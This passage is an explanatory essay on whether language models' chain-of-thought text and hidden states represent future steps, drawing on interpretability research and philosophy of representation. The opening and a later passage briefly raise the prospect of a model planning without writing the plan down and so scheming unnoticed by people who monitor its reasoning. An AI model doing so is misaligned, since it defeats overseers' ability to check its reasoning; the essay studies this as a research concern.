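# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning in language models encodes future-directed content

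## How a language model writes its reasoning, and what is being asked

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their answers by repeating that calculation, one item at a time. The most advanced models now also write out a passage of reasoning before they answer. The passage often looks planned, with a method stated first, then the parts of the problem worked through, then a result. Researchers disagree about whether the words of the reasoning, or the internal states behind them, represent what will come later, or whether each step only follows from the last. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a practical reason for asking. If a model can plan without writing the plan down, it could scheme without being noticed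 by the people who monitor its written reasoning.

### From text to the next token

The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. After "To be or not to", for example, a model might give its highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, in a table for each token in the text, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer computes a new vector from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones, never later ones. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, so a text of 100 tokens in a network of 40 layers has 4,000 hidden states. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax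 function converts these scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

A forward pass produces probabilities for the next token. A separate step, sampling, draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) stress that this procedure commits to a single token at every step, even when several continuations are plausible, and that it uses one forward pass per token, whether the token is easy or hard. A model can later write "wait, that is wrong", but it cannot delete what it has already written.

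### What one step hands to the next

The chosen word carries over from one forward pass to the next, and later positions also draw on the internal states of earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. As Real Python's *key-value cache (KV cache)* explains, each attention layer turns a token's hidden state into three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to give each earlier token a weight, then blends their values according to those weights. The result goes into the new hidden state at the current position.

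A token's key and value never change once the network has computed them, so the software stores them. Raschka's *KV Cache* describes a separate store in each attention block that grows with the text. When a model writes the word "First" at the start of a solution, it therefore passes on both the word and the keys and values from every layer at that position. These keys and values can differ between problems even when the word is the same, and they may carry a good deal of information that a reader couldn't guess from the word.

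The store of keys and values is mainly a way to save time, as Raschka points out. If someone deleted it and gave the network the same text again, the network would compute the same keys and values, apart from rounding, so the store holds no separate record that could survive a change in the text. Work done at an earlier position is available at later ones whether the software kept the results or has to recompute them.

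*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) shows in a diagram of the network that information can move from earlier positions to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but that the written text is the only route from a higher layer back to a lower one. Suppose layer 30 produces an intermediate result while the model is writing token 12. At token 13, layers above 30 can use that result, but layer 5 can use it only if the model has written it out as a word. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, though the model can do a good deal of computation between one word and the next without writing it down.

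### Models that reason in text

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Writing this text gives the network more forward passes and feeds intermediate results back into the bottom layer. According to Millière and Buckner, this allows models to solve problems that require too many sequential steps for a single forward pass.

Developers train a reasoning model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and code. For each token, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. During this stage, the network always predicts from the real preceding text, never from its own output, an arrangement known as teacher forcing. Some developers add extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead, as *Predicting the Order of Upcoming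 Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) explains, but next-token prediction remains the standard. In post-training, developers make the network usable by training it further on examples of prompts and good responses, and on human rankings of its answers.

Reasoning models are further trained to produce a chain of thought before answering, often by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes complete solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of text that scored well more probable. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, note that this method trains the model on text it has generated itself and gives only a single number as reward. That number depends on how the solution ended, but it also changes the probabilities of tokens near the beginning. An opening such as "Let us first factor the expression" becomes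 more likely because solutions that began that way reached the right answer. This doesn't prove that the model represents the outcome when it writes the opening, because a habit of opening well would earn the same reward.

### Three places to look for the future

A small problem makes the alternatives concrete. A shop sells pens in boxes of 12. Mia buys 4 boxes and gives away 15 pens. How many pens does she have left? A model might write:

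> First find how many pens she bought, then subtract the ones she gave away. 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33. Mia has 33 pens left.

The written reasoning could itself contain future-directed content. For example, any English reader can tell that "Then subtract the ones she gave away" refers to a step that has not yet been carried out.

Future-directed content could also be in the hidden states while the model writes those words. After "4 × 12 =", the next token is presumably "48". The hidden states at that point might also carry information about the subtraction to come, or even about 33, which has not yet appeared. They might do so even if the solution left out the opening sentence and didn't announce any later steps. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) begin *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* with a similar puzzle. They print a mathematics problem with its answer and ask at which position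 the model computes the answer.

Alternatively, the model may not encode future steps at all. Once the text has reached "48.", the model can still attend to the problem, the 15 pens have not yet been used, and solutions of this sort usually go on to subtract. Together these make "48 − 15" likely. The opening sentence may be there only because worked solutions often start with one. On this view, the text arrives at 33 because each step was a sensible continuation of the steps before it, and nothing before the subtraction represented 33.

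These possibilities can occur together in one solution. A model may write that it is about to subtract while none of its hidden states encodes the result, and it may represent the next line but not the final one.

*Anticipation in LLMs*, a forum post, tested the "nowhere" view on GPT-4, a 2023 model, with a puzzle that is hard to solve step by step. The model has to reach 50 from 4 by combining three functions, where f squares a number, g adds 2 and h multiplies by 3. The right answer is g(h(f(4))), since 4 squared is 16, times 3 is 48, plus 2 is 50. The function applied last is written first, so the first letter of the answer depends on the whole calculation. GPT-4 answered f(g(h(4))), which it correctly evaluated as 196 when asked. The post concluded that GPT-4 had picked the first letter without working out what would follow. When told to try several combinations in writing before answering,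 GPT-4 found the right one.

This is weak evidence about models in general, as the post partly acknowledges. A model that fails to look ahead on one kind of puzzle may still look ahead on others, and GPT-4 is now an old model. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites growing evidence that language models plan over whole sequences. The GPT-4 test was also behavioural, meaning it examined only the model's output.

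### Looking inside

Researchers use probes and interventions to study hidden states directly. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from hidden states. Millière and Buckner give the example of a simple classifier that predicts, from hidden states alone, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If it does well on new sentences, the states carry that information, but the network may not use it. An intervention is a deliberate change to a hidden state, made to see how the output changes. In the grammar example, researchers remove the information about the subject's number and check whether verbs stop agreeing with their subjects.

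A feature is a direction or unit in the network's internal activity that researchers link to one concept. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) define a feature as a direction in the space of hidden states. Its strength at a given moment is the inner product of that direction with the hidden state. Hanna and Ameisen instead use the units of a helper network as features, because most of these units are zero on any given input and each should respond to only one concept. They can then intervene by setting a unit to zero and observing the output. In both cases, the feature carries a representation of a concept and is distinct from the concept itself.

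### Why "it only predicts the next token" does not settle the matter

The objective used to train a language model does not fully describe what the model does. People often overlook this when they argue that the question is confused, on the grounds that a model predicts the next token and so nothing in it can be about any later one. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. The argument also ignores the later stages of training.

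There is also a simpler objection, and it needs only arithmetic. Take a sentence from Hanna and Ameisen's tests, "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppose (the figures are invented) that it continues with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "an auditor" 10%, "a bookkeeper" 25% and "a clerk" 5%. The correct probability for the next token "an" is then 60% plus 10%, or 70%. In general, for a given text,

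P("an") = Σ P("an" followed by *w*),

where the sum runs over every word *w* that might come after. English uses "a" much more often than "an", so a predictor that went by the frequency of the articles alone would favour "a" here and do badly. To predict "an" well, a model has to produce a number that depends on which nouns are likely to follow it. Good next-token prediction already depends on later words.

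Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, carry the same sum through to the end of the text. They compare ordinary language models with energy-based models, which score a whole sequence at once, and prove that each model of one kind corresponds to exactly one of the other. For the two to match, the score *q* that a language model gives to a next token *y* after a text *s* must have the form

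*q*(*s*, *y*) = *r*(*s*, *y*) + *V*(*s* with *y* added).

Here *r* is the token's own contribution to the score of the sequence, and *V* summarizes the value of everything that could follow *y*. *V* is the logarithm of the sum of exp(*q*) over all possible next tokens. Each of those *q* scores contains its own *V*, and so on until a token that ends the text, which has no *V* term.

No model can compute this by listing every possible continuation, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10 to the power 47 continuations of only ten tokens. A trained network must have found some shortcut, but the theorem does not identify it. The theorem also describes a perfect fit to the data and, as Blondel and colleagues acknowledge, does not account for the errors of real training.

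Those errors can be severe. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, from 2024, reports a path-finding task on a graph in which a model must in effect work out a later token before it can choose an earlier one. Networks trained by teacher forcing failed completely, even on new problems of the same kind they were trained on. Blondel and colleagues reply that the best solution does look ahead, and that the difficulty is in reaching it. Both can be right, in which case the training objective allows lookahead but does not guarantee it.

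Pretraining can also reward a hidden state for what it contributes to predictions many tokens later, even though each term in the objective concerns only one next token. A prediction at token 50 draws on keys and values from token 10, so training to reduce the error at token 50 also adjusts how the network computes its states at token 10. Wu and colleagues write the full training signal as a sum over pairs of positions, one where a computation happens and one where an error shows up, and in many of these pairs the error comes later than the computation.

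None of this shows that a model represents the later word. A network could give "an" a probability of 70% because an internal state represents "accountant" and raises the probability of the matching article, which is roughly what Hanna and Ameisen report for one model. It could also have learned a direct link from phrases like "financial records" to "an", with no internal state in between that represents a noun. Both networks would output the same probability, and in both it would depend on the words that tend to come next. The question is whether such dependence on a later word ever amounts to representing that word.

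## What carries a representation and what it represents

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The vehicle of a road map of Wales is a sheet of paper with ink on it, and the content is the layout of Wales's roads and towns. The vehicle can have properties that what it represents lacks, such as being flat and fitting in a glove box. People confuse vehicle and content more easily than this example suggests. Millikan (1991), in *Perceptual Content and Fregean Myth*, recalls that her small daughter once woke up in her mother's bed and announced that she had seen her mother's dream. The girl thought the dream belonged to the bed's owner because she had dreamed it in that bed.

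In a neural network, a vehicle might be a pattern of activity in a hidden state, and its content might be that the subject of the sentence is plural. Suppose that in the problem about Mia's pens, a pattern in the hidden state after "4 × 12 =" represents 33, the final answer, which the model has yet to write. The pattern can occur before the answer it represents is written, just as a map in London can represent Wales. Distinguishing vehicle from content removes one reason to think that networks couldn't contain such patterns, but only experiments can show whether they do.

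### "Feature" as a name for both

Researchers use the word "feature" both for what carries a representation and for what it represents. The philosopher Iwan Williams shows this with quotations from two influential papers in his post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* Olah and colleagues (2020) treat features as parts of an image-recognition network when they write that weights connect them. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that neurons recognize "dog related features" such as heads, which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for things in an image, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also describe features as directions in the network's activity.

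"Feature" can mean either a unit inside the network or the thing that unit represents, and the ambiguity matters when researchers look for plans. Suppose a researcher reports a "feature for the final answer" near the start of a solution. In the first sense, the researcher has found a unit that may carry a representation of the answer, but still has to show that it represents the answer and not something correlated with it, such as the size of the numbers in the problem. Using the second sense assumes that the answer is represented, which is what the researcher needed to show.

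Williams recommends asking separately what a model represents and how it does so. The first question is about content, such as whether an image model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. The second is about vehicles, such as whether the model uses one unit or a direction across many units, and in which layer. A reader replied under the post that there is a more troublesome ambiguity in how researchers identify features. They find some by their statistical behaviour and others by their effect on the whole computation, and a pattern with striking statistics may have no effect on the computation.

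### Picking out the vehicle

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, asks researchers to be explicit about which entities in a network they credit with content. He proposes that in some networks these entities, the vehicles of content, are clusters of hidden-layer states. Each possible pattern of activity in a layer of 80 units can be treated as a point in an 80-dimensional space, and after training, the points for different inputs often form clusters. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg found such clusters in NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. When they grouped its hidden states by closeness, vowels fell into one broad cluster and consonants into another.

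The next layer responds to nearby points in similar ways, so the network handles a new input that falls inside an existing cluster as it handled the training examples there. If the new input has the property those examples shared, the network will probably handle it correctly; if not, the network has misrepresented it. Shea credits clusters with content because doing so explains how a network can correctly handle inputs that were not in its training data.

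Shea later argued in *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013) that the machinery alone may not determine what the vehicles are. He imagines a device that takes two screens of lit-up blobs and produces a third, multiplying the numbers of blobs and adding their total areas. Given 3 blobs covering 10 square centimetres and 4 blobs covering 6, it would show 12 blobs covering 16. A teacher could use the device to demonstrate multiplication, where each separate blob counts and its exact size doesn't matter. A printer could use the same device to add up the ink that two patterns need, where only the area matters and the gaps between blobs are irrelevant.

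In language models, too, researchers can sort the same hidden states by the next token or by the answer the solution eventually reaches, and they may get quite different groups. A grouping picks out a vehicle only if the network's later computation responds to the difference between the groups.

### When the representing happens

The timing of a representation can differ from the timing it represents. For example, a person can read "The empire lasted a hundred years" in two seconds. *Time and the Observer* (Dennett and Kinsbourne, 1992) uses this distinction in an argument about how the brain keeps track of the order of events. Its main illustration is the British Empire before the telegraph. Diplomats sign a peace treaty in Belgium on day 1, and armies that have not heard of it fight a battle at New Orleans on day 15. News of the battle reaches Calcutta on day 35, and news of the treaty,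 sent by a slow overland route, arrives on day 40. The British commander in Calcutta hears about the battle first, but he knows that the treaty came first because the letters are dated. The order in which the letters, or vehicles, arrive is therefore different from the order of events in their content. This can also happen within a single phrase, since "B after A" puts B first on the page but represents A as earlier.

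The philosopher D. H. Mellor argued that perceptions of order must themselves come in order, although perceptions of colour need not be coloured. He thought that to see one event precede another, a person must see the earlier one first. Dennett and Kinsbourne reject this but grant that timing can determine what is represented in the first place. Whether a spot on a cinema screen moves left or right may depend only on which of two frames comes first, so some part of the visual system has to register that order as it happens. The brain can then pass on "moving right" at any later time. A representation may also need to arrive in time to be useful. A message saying that a missile was launched at 6:04 stays accurate, but by 6:05 it may be useless to anyone trying to stop the missile.

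Both points apply to language models. Order helps determine content, since "48 − 15" and "15 − 48" contain the same tokens but mean different things. Timing matters too, because a state that represents the last word of a line can help the model lead up to that word only if it occurs before the model has written the words in between. Within these limits, a hidden state at token 12 may represent something at token 3, at token 40, or outside the text.

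The comparison with letters fails on causation. The treaty caused the letter that reported it, but a word at token 40 cannot cause a hidden state at token 12. If that state is about the later word, it must get its content in some other way, and theories of content differ on how.

### Two arguments about plans

People who argue about chain of thought often slide from vehicle to content or from one vehicle to another. One argument is that the text comes out step by step, so it cannot hold a plan:

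1. The model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, and no token depends on later ones.
2. A text written in this way is a sequence of separate steps.
3. A sequence of separate steps cannot represent a whole course of action.
4. So the chain of thought holds no plan.

Premise 1 is true of ordinary language models, and premise 2 is harmless if it only describes how the text is produced. Premise 3 is false. Someone dictating a recipe over the phone says one word at a time, but the listener learns a whole course of action. Millikan cites Kant's suggestion that Hume made the same mistake, confusing a succession of representations with a representation of succession.

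Later tokens don't influence earlier states, but the earlier states might still represent later tokens. Researchers have to examine the states to find out. A defender could fall back on the claim that the model chooses each token without representing anything later. That claim would rule out planning in the hidden states, but it doesn't follow from premise 1.

The opposite argument is that the text describes later steps, so the model plans:

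1. The chain of thought contains sentences about later steps, such as "then subtract the ones she gave away".
2. The model wrote those sentences.
3. Whatever writes a sentence about a later step has an internal state that represents the step and guides the writer towards it.
4. So the model plans.

Premise 3 is again the problem. An email program can send "I will reply when I return on Monday" even though nothing in it represents replying except the stored message. The sentence is about the future because of how English speakers use those words, and their usage doesn't give the system that produces the sentence a second representation with the same content.

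People can start stating a conclusion before they have worked it out. In *What Do Language Models Model?* (2025), the philosopher Colin Klein quotes an essay in which the German writer Heinrich von Kleist describes explaining an unsolved problem to his sister. Kleist would begin boldly, with only a vague idea of where he was going, and would work out the thought because the sentence needed an ending. If a language model writes "then subtract" only because such phrases are common, later steps can still draw on the phrase, so the text may come to work as a plan even if no plan produced it.

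How a vehicle comes about and whether its content concerns the future are therefore independent questions, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Content about something later | Content not about something later |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle comes in sequence | "Then subtract the ones she gave away", which the model writes token by token | "Mia buys 4 boxes", which the model copies token by token from the problem |
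| Vehicle is there all at once | The internal state for "accountant" that Hanna and Ameisen report before the model writes "an" | A hidden state that marks the subject of the sentence so far as plural |

Text written one step at a time can still contain a plan for later steps. Wording that describes a plan is not enough to establish that the model's internal activations also represent one. Sequential text and internal activations are less distinct than they look, though, because a model can attend to all of its earlier text at once, even though it wrote that text in sequence.

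### Where a model could carry a plan

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that there is no reason to expect only one kind of thing in a network to carry representations. At least four kinds of thing in a reasoning model could do so.

The visible words are the easiest to inspect, since any reader can check whether a sentence mentions a later step. But the model may not use those words with their ordinary meanings.

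A single hidden state may also carry a representation of something other than the word at its position. Klein gave the first GPT model the text "when lions eat humans they get a bad" and converted the hidden states at each layer into their highest-scoring tokens. The state at "bad" gave "bad" in the lower layers, "taste" further up, and "feeling", the model's prediction for the next word, after the last layer. This example shows only next-token prediction, which every language model must do, while the dispute is about words and steps further ahead.

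The vehicle could also be a pattern spread over many stored states. In Mia's problem, the keys and values at "gives away" might carry the operation while those at "15" carry the amount, so that no single state represents "subtract 15". On Mallory's account, relations between vectors can represent something, provided the network has an operation that uses them. Attention is such an operation, since it compares vectors at different positions. The pieces may therefore form a plan only when a later query combines them. A probe trained on one hidden state would miss the pattern, while a probe trained on all the states might combine the pieces itself.

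Finally, Mallory separates content stored in the weights from content in the activity that passes through the network. The weights are the same whether the model is counting pens or drafting a contract, so they can hold general dispositions, such as subtracting whatever someone gave away, but not the plan for one particular solution. Shea (2021), in *Moving Beyond Content‐Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a basic trained network as a large collection of dispositions to answer inputs with outputs. A disposition to subtract does not by itself represent a future subtraction, so a model's orderly solution may come from such dispositions without the model representing later steps in advance.

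### Whether the form of a vehicle limits its content

The form of a representation puts some limits on what it can represent. A shopping list, for example, is a poor way to show how a shop's aisles connect, however long the list is. The argument from step-by-step writing would have better support if the hidden states of a transformer, the attention-based design behind most current language models, had a form too simple to represent plans.

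Klein's work could support such an objection, although he asks a different question, which is whether language models model human linguistic ability or only the text they were trained on. He calls the structure of a vehicle its format. Sets are sublinear, because their members have no order. Lists are linear, because each item comes before or after every other. Trees and graphs are supralinear, because their parts stand in further relations, such as one item branching from another. ("Linear" here means list-like and is unrelated to linear algebra.) A vehicle has a given format only if the system can perform the right operations on it. For example, a photograph of a family tree carries the same information as a genealogist's database, but a program can't look up someone's grandmother by following links in the photograph.

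His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human language use depends on supralinear formats. Klein takes this from cognitive science, including Noam Chomsky's argument that merely word-by-word models cannot handle syntax.
2. In a GPT-style transformer, adding words to the end of a text does not change the states at earlier positions. Klein calls this substring invariance. If *T* is the network and *X*[*n*] is the first *n* tokens of a text *X*, then *T*(*X*[*n*]) ≈ *T*(*X*)[*n*].
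3. Building a tree from a sentence requires tying later words to earlier ones. "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant" begin alike, but "fish" is a verb in one and a noun in the other, and only the later words show which.
4. The network's other operations treat all positions alike, so they don't supply the missing structure.
5. So the hidden states have at most a linear format, and transformers do not process language as people do.

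Premise 2 is well supported, since the same fact allows software to store keys and values without ever updating them. The inference to the conclusion is weaker, because the state at "rod" can record that "fish" was a verb even though the state at "fish" can't change. Klein recognizes this and concedes that his is "not an entirely knockdown argument". He replies that each position would have to carry the whole structure up to that point, and that he can find no obvious mechanism for this. He also limits the argument to very simple models, and released the paper as an unfinished draft that he was not entirely happy with.

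*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) surveys existing ideas about how vectors can carry composed structure. If a network simply adds a vector for "cat" to a vector for "fish", the total is the same whether the cat eats the fish or the fish eats the cat. If it uses one group of directions for the eater and another for the food, the totals differ, so a single vector can hold the relation. The survey presents such schemes as possible clues to how trained networks work. They suggest where the mechanism Klein could not find might lie, but they don't refute him. His objection concerns arbitrarily complex structures, which would eventually run out of space because each vector in the model he used has only 768 numbers, but a plan for Mia's problem has two steps and needs much less space.

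It is also not settled that tree-like content needs a tree-like vehicle. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, describes this as the issue dividing two schools of cognitive science. Defenders of a language of thought hold that structured thinking requires matching structure in the underlying processes, while connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, allow that it may not.

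Even if Klein is right about formats, his claim implies little about plans. "Multiply, then subtract" is a list, and representing a single future word requires even less structure. A format in his sense doesn't determine content, so a list of tomorrow's errands has the same format as a list of yesterday's. Klein also accepts that transformers represent facts about language and its structure, and denies only that these representations have the same format as human ones.

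The format might still limit what kinds of plan a model can hold. A plan with several branches, or one the model has to revise after a discovery, is harder to keep in hidden states that never change once the network has computed them. The network would have to rebuild the plan at later positions, and Klein notes that this becomes more demanding as the text gets longer. A model can avoid part of this difficulty by writing the branches down and referring back to them. If Klein is even roughly right, hidden states should hold short, simple plans more easily than long, branching ones.

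Klein's own account of transformers also allows for future-directed content. He suggests that a transformer tracks the states of a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads one symbol after another. To do this, the network only has to produce a list with one state for each token, and it can often do so without working through the states in order. For a machine that goes to state A whenever it reads 0 and to state B whenever it reads 1, the network can replace every 0 with A and every 1 with B in one parallel step. But if the automaton could have generated the training text, its state after each token has to determine what may come next. After "4 × 12 = 48" in Mia's problem, the automaton would be in a state that a subtraction usually follows, and it would be in a different state if Mia had given nothing away. Whether being in such a state counts as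 representing the subtraction depends on what gives an internal state its content.

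## When an internal state is about the future

Researchers who write that a hidden state "encodes the future" may mean any of three things. The state may correlate with something that comes later, as a falling barometer correlates with rain. It may predict what comes later, as a weather forecast does. Or it may help bring it about, as a shopping list does. A forecast is descriptive because it should match what happens, so a dry day makes a forecast of rain wrong. A shopping list is directive, meaning that what happens should match the list. If the shopper comes home without the milk on the list, the list is unfulfilled but not wrong.

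Language models can fall between these cases. For example, if a small network always writes the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, does its hidden state at "0" encode the 6?

| | Correlates with what comes later | Predicts it | Brings it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling barometer | Yes, rain often follows | Only when someone uses it to make a forecast | No |
| Forecast of rain | Yes, if the forecaster is any good | Yes, and a dry day makes it wrong | No |
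| Shopping list | Yes, most shoppers buy most of the list | No | Yes, through the shopper |
| State at "0" in the network | Not strictly, because the 6 never varies | Nothing shows that it does | It is a cause of the 6, but perhaps only as the first domino in a row is a cause of the last one's fall |

If a network always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe trained to predict the 6 from the network's state at the 0 would always be right, but so would a probe that ignored the state and always answered 6. If the network sometimes wrote 1, 3, 5, 7 instead, its state at the first number would correlate with the last number. Even then, anyone could predict the last number just as well from the first, without examining the state.

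Scrambling the state also doesn't establish whether it is about the future. The 6 may never appear, but the network may only be adding 2 to the last number it wrote. Changing the third number to 5 would help distinguish these cases. A network that adds 2 will write 7, while one with 6 as its target might still write 6, as would one that had memorized which number goes fourth.

Language models raise a further difficulty, because what a model predicts is often what it is about to write itself. While it reads a prompt, the next word is already fixed, so a state about that word can at most predict it. While it generates text, the same state also makes the word more probable and so helps to produce it. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, allows for states that are both descriptive and directive, which Millikan called "pushmi-pullyu" representations. The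 two roles differ in what changes when the state and the world don't match. A forecaster who sees the sun come out revises the forecast, whereas a shopper who notices that the milk is missing adds it to the basket. To test for these roles, a researcher could insert an unexpected word into a model's text and check whether its later states change to fit the new text or its later words return to the original course.

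### What theories of content require

Philosophers disagree about what gives an internal state its content. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) survey informational, causal, structural and function-based theories and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each. Their argument concerns representation in general, and some of these conditions are harder to meet when the content is about the future.

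On an informational theory, content depends on what a state makes more or less probable. A hidden state *h* carries information about a later word *w* if

P(*w* | *h*) ≠ P(*w*).

This formula does not depend on the order of events, so a state can carry information about future events as well as past ones. The formula therefore has an advantage over theories on which a state represents whatever caused it. A later word cannot cause an earlier state, so a causal theory would have to appeal to the word's appearances in the training text.

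The informational condition is too easy to meet, though. Ward recounts the philosopher William Ramsey's argument that the immune system responds reliably to infections without representing them. Some philosophers think Ramsey dismisses such detectors too quickly. But correlation alone also can't explain how a state could be wrong. If a barometer falls and no rain comes, that shows only that the correlation is slightly weaker than it seemed, not that the barometer misrepresented the weather.

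Structural theories require more. A set of states represents something if the relations among the states match relations in the thing, and if the system uses that match, as a driver uses the match between a map and the roads. In the problem about Mia's pens, the state for multiplying and the state for subtracting would have to be related in a way that corresponds to the order of the steps, and the network would have to use that relation when choosing what to write. Ward reports a suggestion of Ramsey's, which fits plans well, that someone who reasons with a model of a thing may conclude either that the thing is like the model or that it should be made like the model. For example, someone could draw the first conclusion from a floor plan of an existing house and the second from a builder's blueprint.

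Iwan Williams defends a cautious version of this approach in an article summarized on the PhilPeople page *Iwan Williams*. He argues that models trained only on text may represent the real world through such correspondences, but that researchers must first rule out more modest accounts of what the states represent. For example, a state might represent the token "33" rather than the number of pens Mia has left. This distinction matters less here, because either representation would be future-directed if the model had not yet reached the answer.

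Function-based theories explain error best. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a short proposal from 2026, illustrates them with the example of a frog. Some activity in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them reproduce because it carried information about flies, so the same activity in a frog today has the function of carrying that information. If a passing pellet triggers the activity, it fails to perform that function, and the frog misrepresents the pellet as a fly. Similarly, a hidden state would be about a coming subtraction if its function were to carry information about the subtraction, or to get the model to perform it.

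### How a hidden state could get a function

"Function" has two common meanings. In the weaker sense, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the working of the whole. In the stronger sense, its function is the contribution that explains why the part is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping.

Williams applies this distinction to language models in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Iwan Williams*. An intervention can show that a state has a directive function in the weaker sense by showing that the state makes the model write something. The stronger sense depends on training, and a model generates no text while it is trained to predict the next token of fixed text. This kind of training therefore can't have kept a state because it steers the model's own writing, even if the state turns out to do so later.

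Reinforcement learning is different because it trains the model on solutions the model wrote itself. This training could preserve an internal state because the state steers solutions towards right answers, but it would also reward a mere habit of starting solutions well. Most current reasoning models have gone through both kinds of training, and a state that began as a predictor in the first may have come to steer solutions in the second.

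Wu and colleagues showed that training on fixed text can preserve an earlier state because it helps with later predictions. Such training is therefore still enough to give the state a descriptive function that concerns later words.

*Doing without etiological functions* proposes to define an AI system's function without reference to its training history. The system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function is then whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

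One objection is that engineers don't know what the components of a neural network do, so they can't intend anything for them. The proposal's reply is an analogy with ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because that is how the concrete did what the Romans wanted it to do.

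On this account, if a state helps a mathematics tutor reach 33 by carrying information about the subtraction, then carrying that information is its function, and the state misrepresents if it occurs when no subtraction is coming. This suits researchers who want to know why a model succeeds or fails at the work people give it, but it is much less suited to concerns about hidden scheming. A state that steers a model against its users' purposes contributes nothing to those purposes, so steering is not its deployment function. A theory that drew content only from deployment functions would therefore give the state no content about where it is steering the model. With a history-based theory, researchers could at least ask whether training had rewarded the steering.

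### Triggers and plans

A state can reliably cause something without representing it. Ward calls such states triggers. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but it would be odd to call them a command to do so. A nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract without representing the instruction "contract".

Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. A honeybee's dance meets both conditions because it gets other bees to a particular patch of nectar, and how they must fly to get there depends on the wind. An intention to get the last ingredient for dinner also meets them, since it might lead someone to go to the grocery store, to a neighbour or out to the garden. The contribution must be specific, which excludes general support. Some states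 of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, but they don't represent throwing because they do the same for most other movements. The state need not produce different behaviours in practice, as long as it would bring about its outcome another way if something blocked the usual one.

This contrasts with a tradition going back to the philosopher David Lewis, in which a signal counts as directive when its receiver always responds in the same way. Ward replies that Lewis's followers assume that the signal represents something and ask only what kind of content it has. If a fixed response were enough for representation, the heart's pumping would count as a directive signal to the blood.

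In the toy network, the state at "0" leads to 6 only through 2 and 4, so Ward would presumably call it a trigger. A language model's state for "accountant" would count as more than a trigger if it could lead the model to that word through sentences with different structures. Researchers can test this by holding the state fixed, changing the text around it and checking whether the model still produces the word.

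The weak point in Ward's account is how to count behaviours. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are different behaviours, it has many ways of circulating blood and counts as a representation after all. Ward sketches two replies and admits that both have problems. The purpose of an explanation might decide which differences count, or two behaviours might differ only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. The problem is worse for language models, because moving a comma produces a different string of tokens. A claim that one state reaches its outcome by several routes is convincing only if the routes differ substantially.

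### Intentions and function vectors

Intentions are the most familiar directive states about the future. In "Intention-like representations in language models?", Williams compares them with states that researchers have found in models. He takes five properties of intentions from the philosophical literature, drawing heavily on Michael Bratman's work on planning.

Intentions have a directive function. Someone who intends to put beer in the fridge has to go and do it, whereas a belief that there is beer in the fridge is wrong if there is none. Intentions can be about the immediate or distant future, from clicking one's fingers now to retiring in thirty years. They also vary in abstraction: a dancer may intend an exact movement of the arm, but an intention to get a well-paid job leaves open which job and how to get it. They involve commitment, because they settle a choice between competing desires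 and tend to persist. They also take part in planning. Someone who intends to go on holiday next summer has to work out how to get there, and should turn down invitations for the same week.

Williams compares intentions with two kinds of internal state, function vectors and output features. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) described function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, which reports an experiment on how models pick up a task from examples. Given the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", and then the word "up", a model can answer "down" without being told to find opposites. To find what carries the task inside the network, Todd and colleagues focused on attention heads, the units within each layer that perform attention in parallel.

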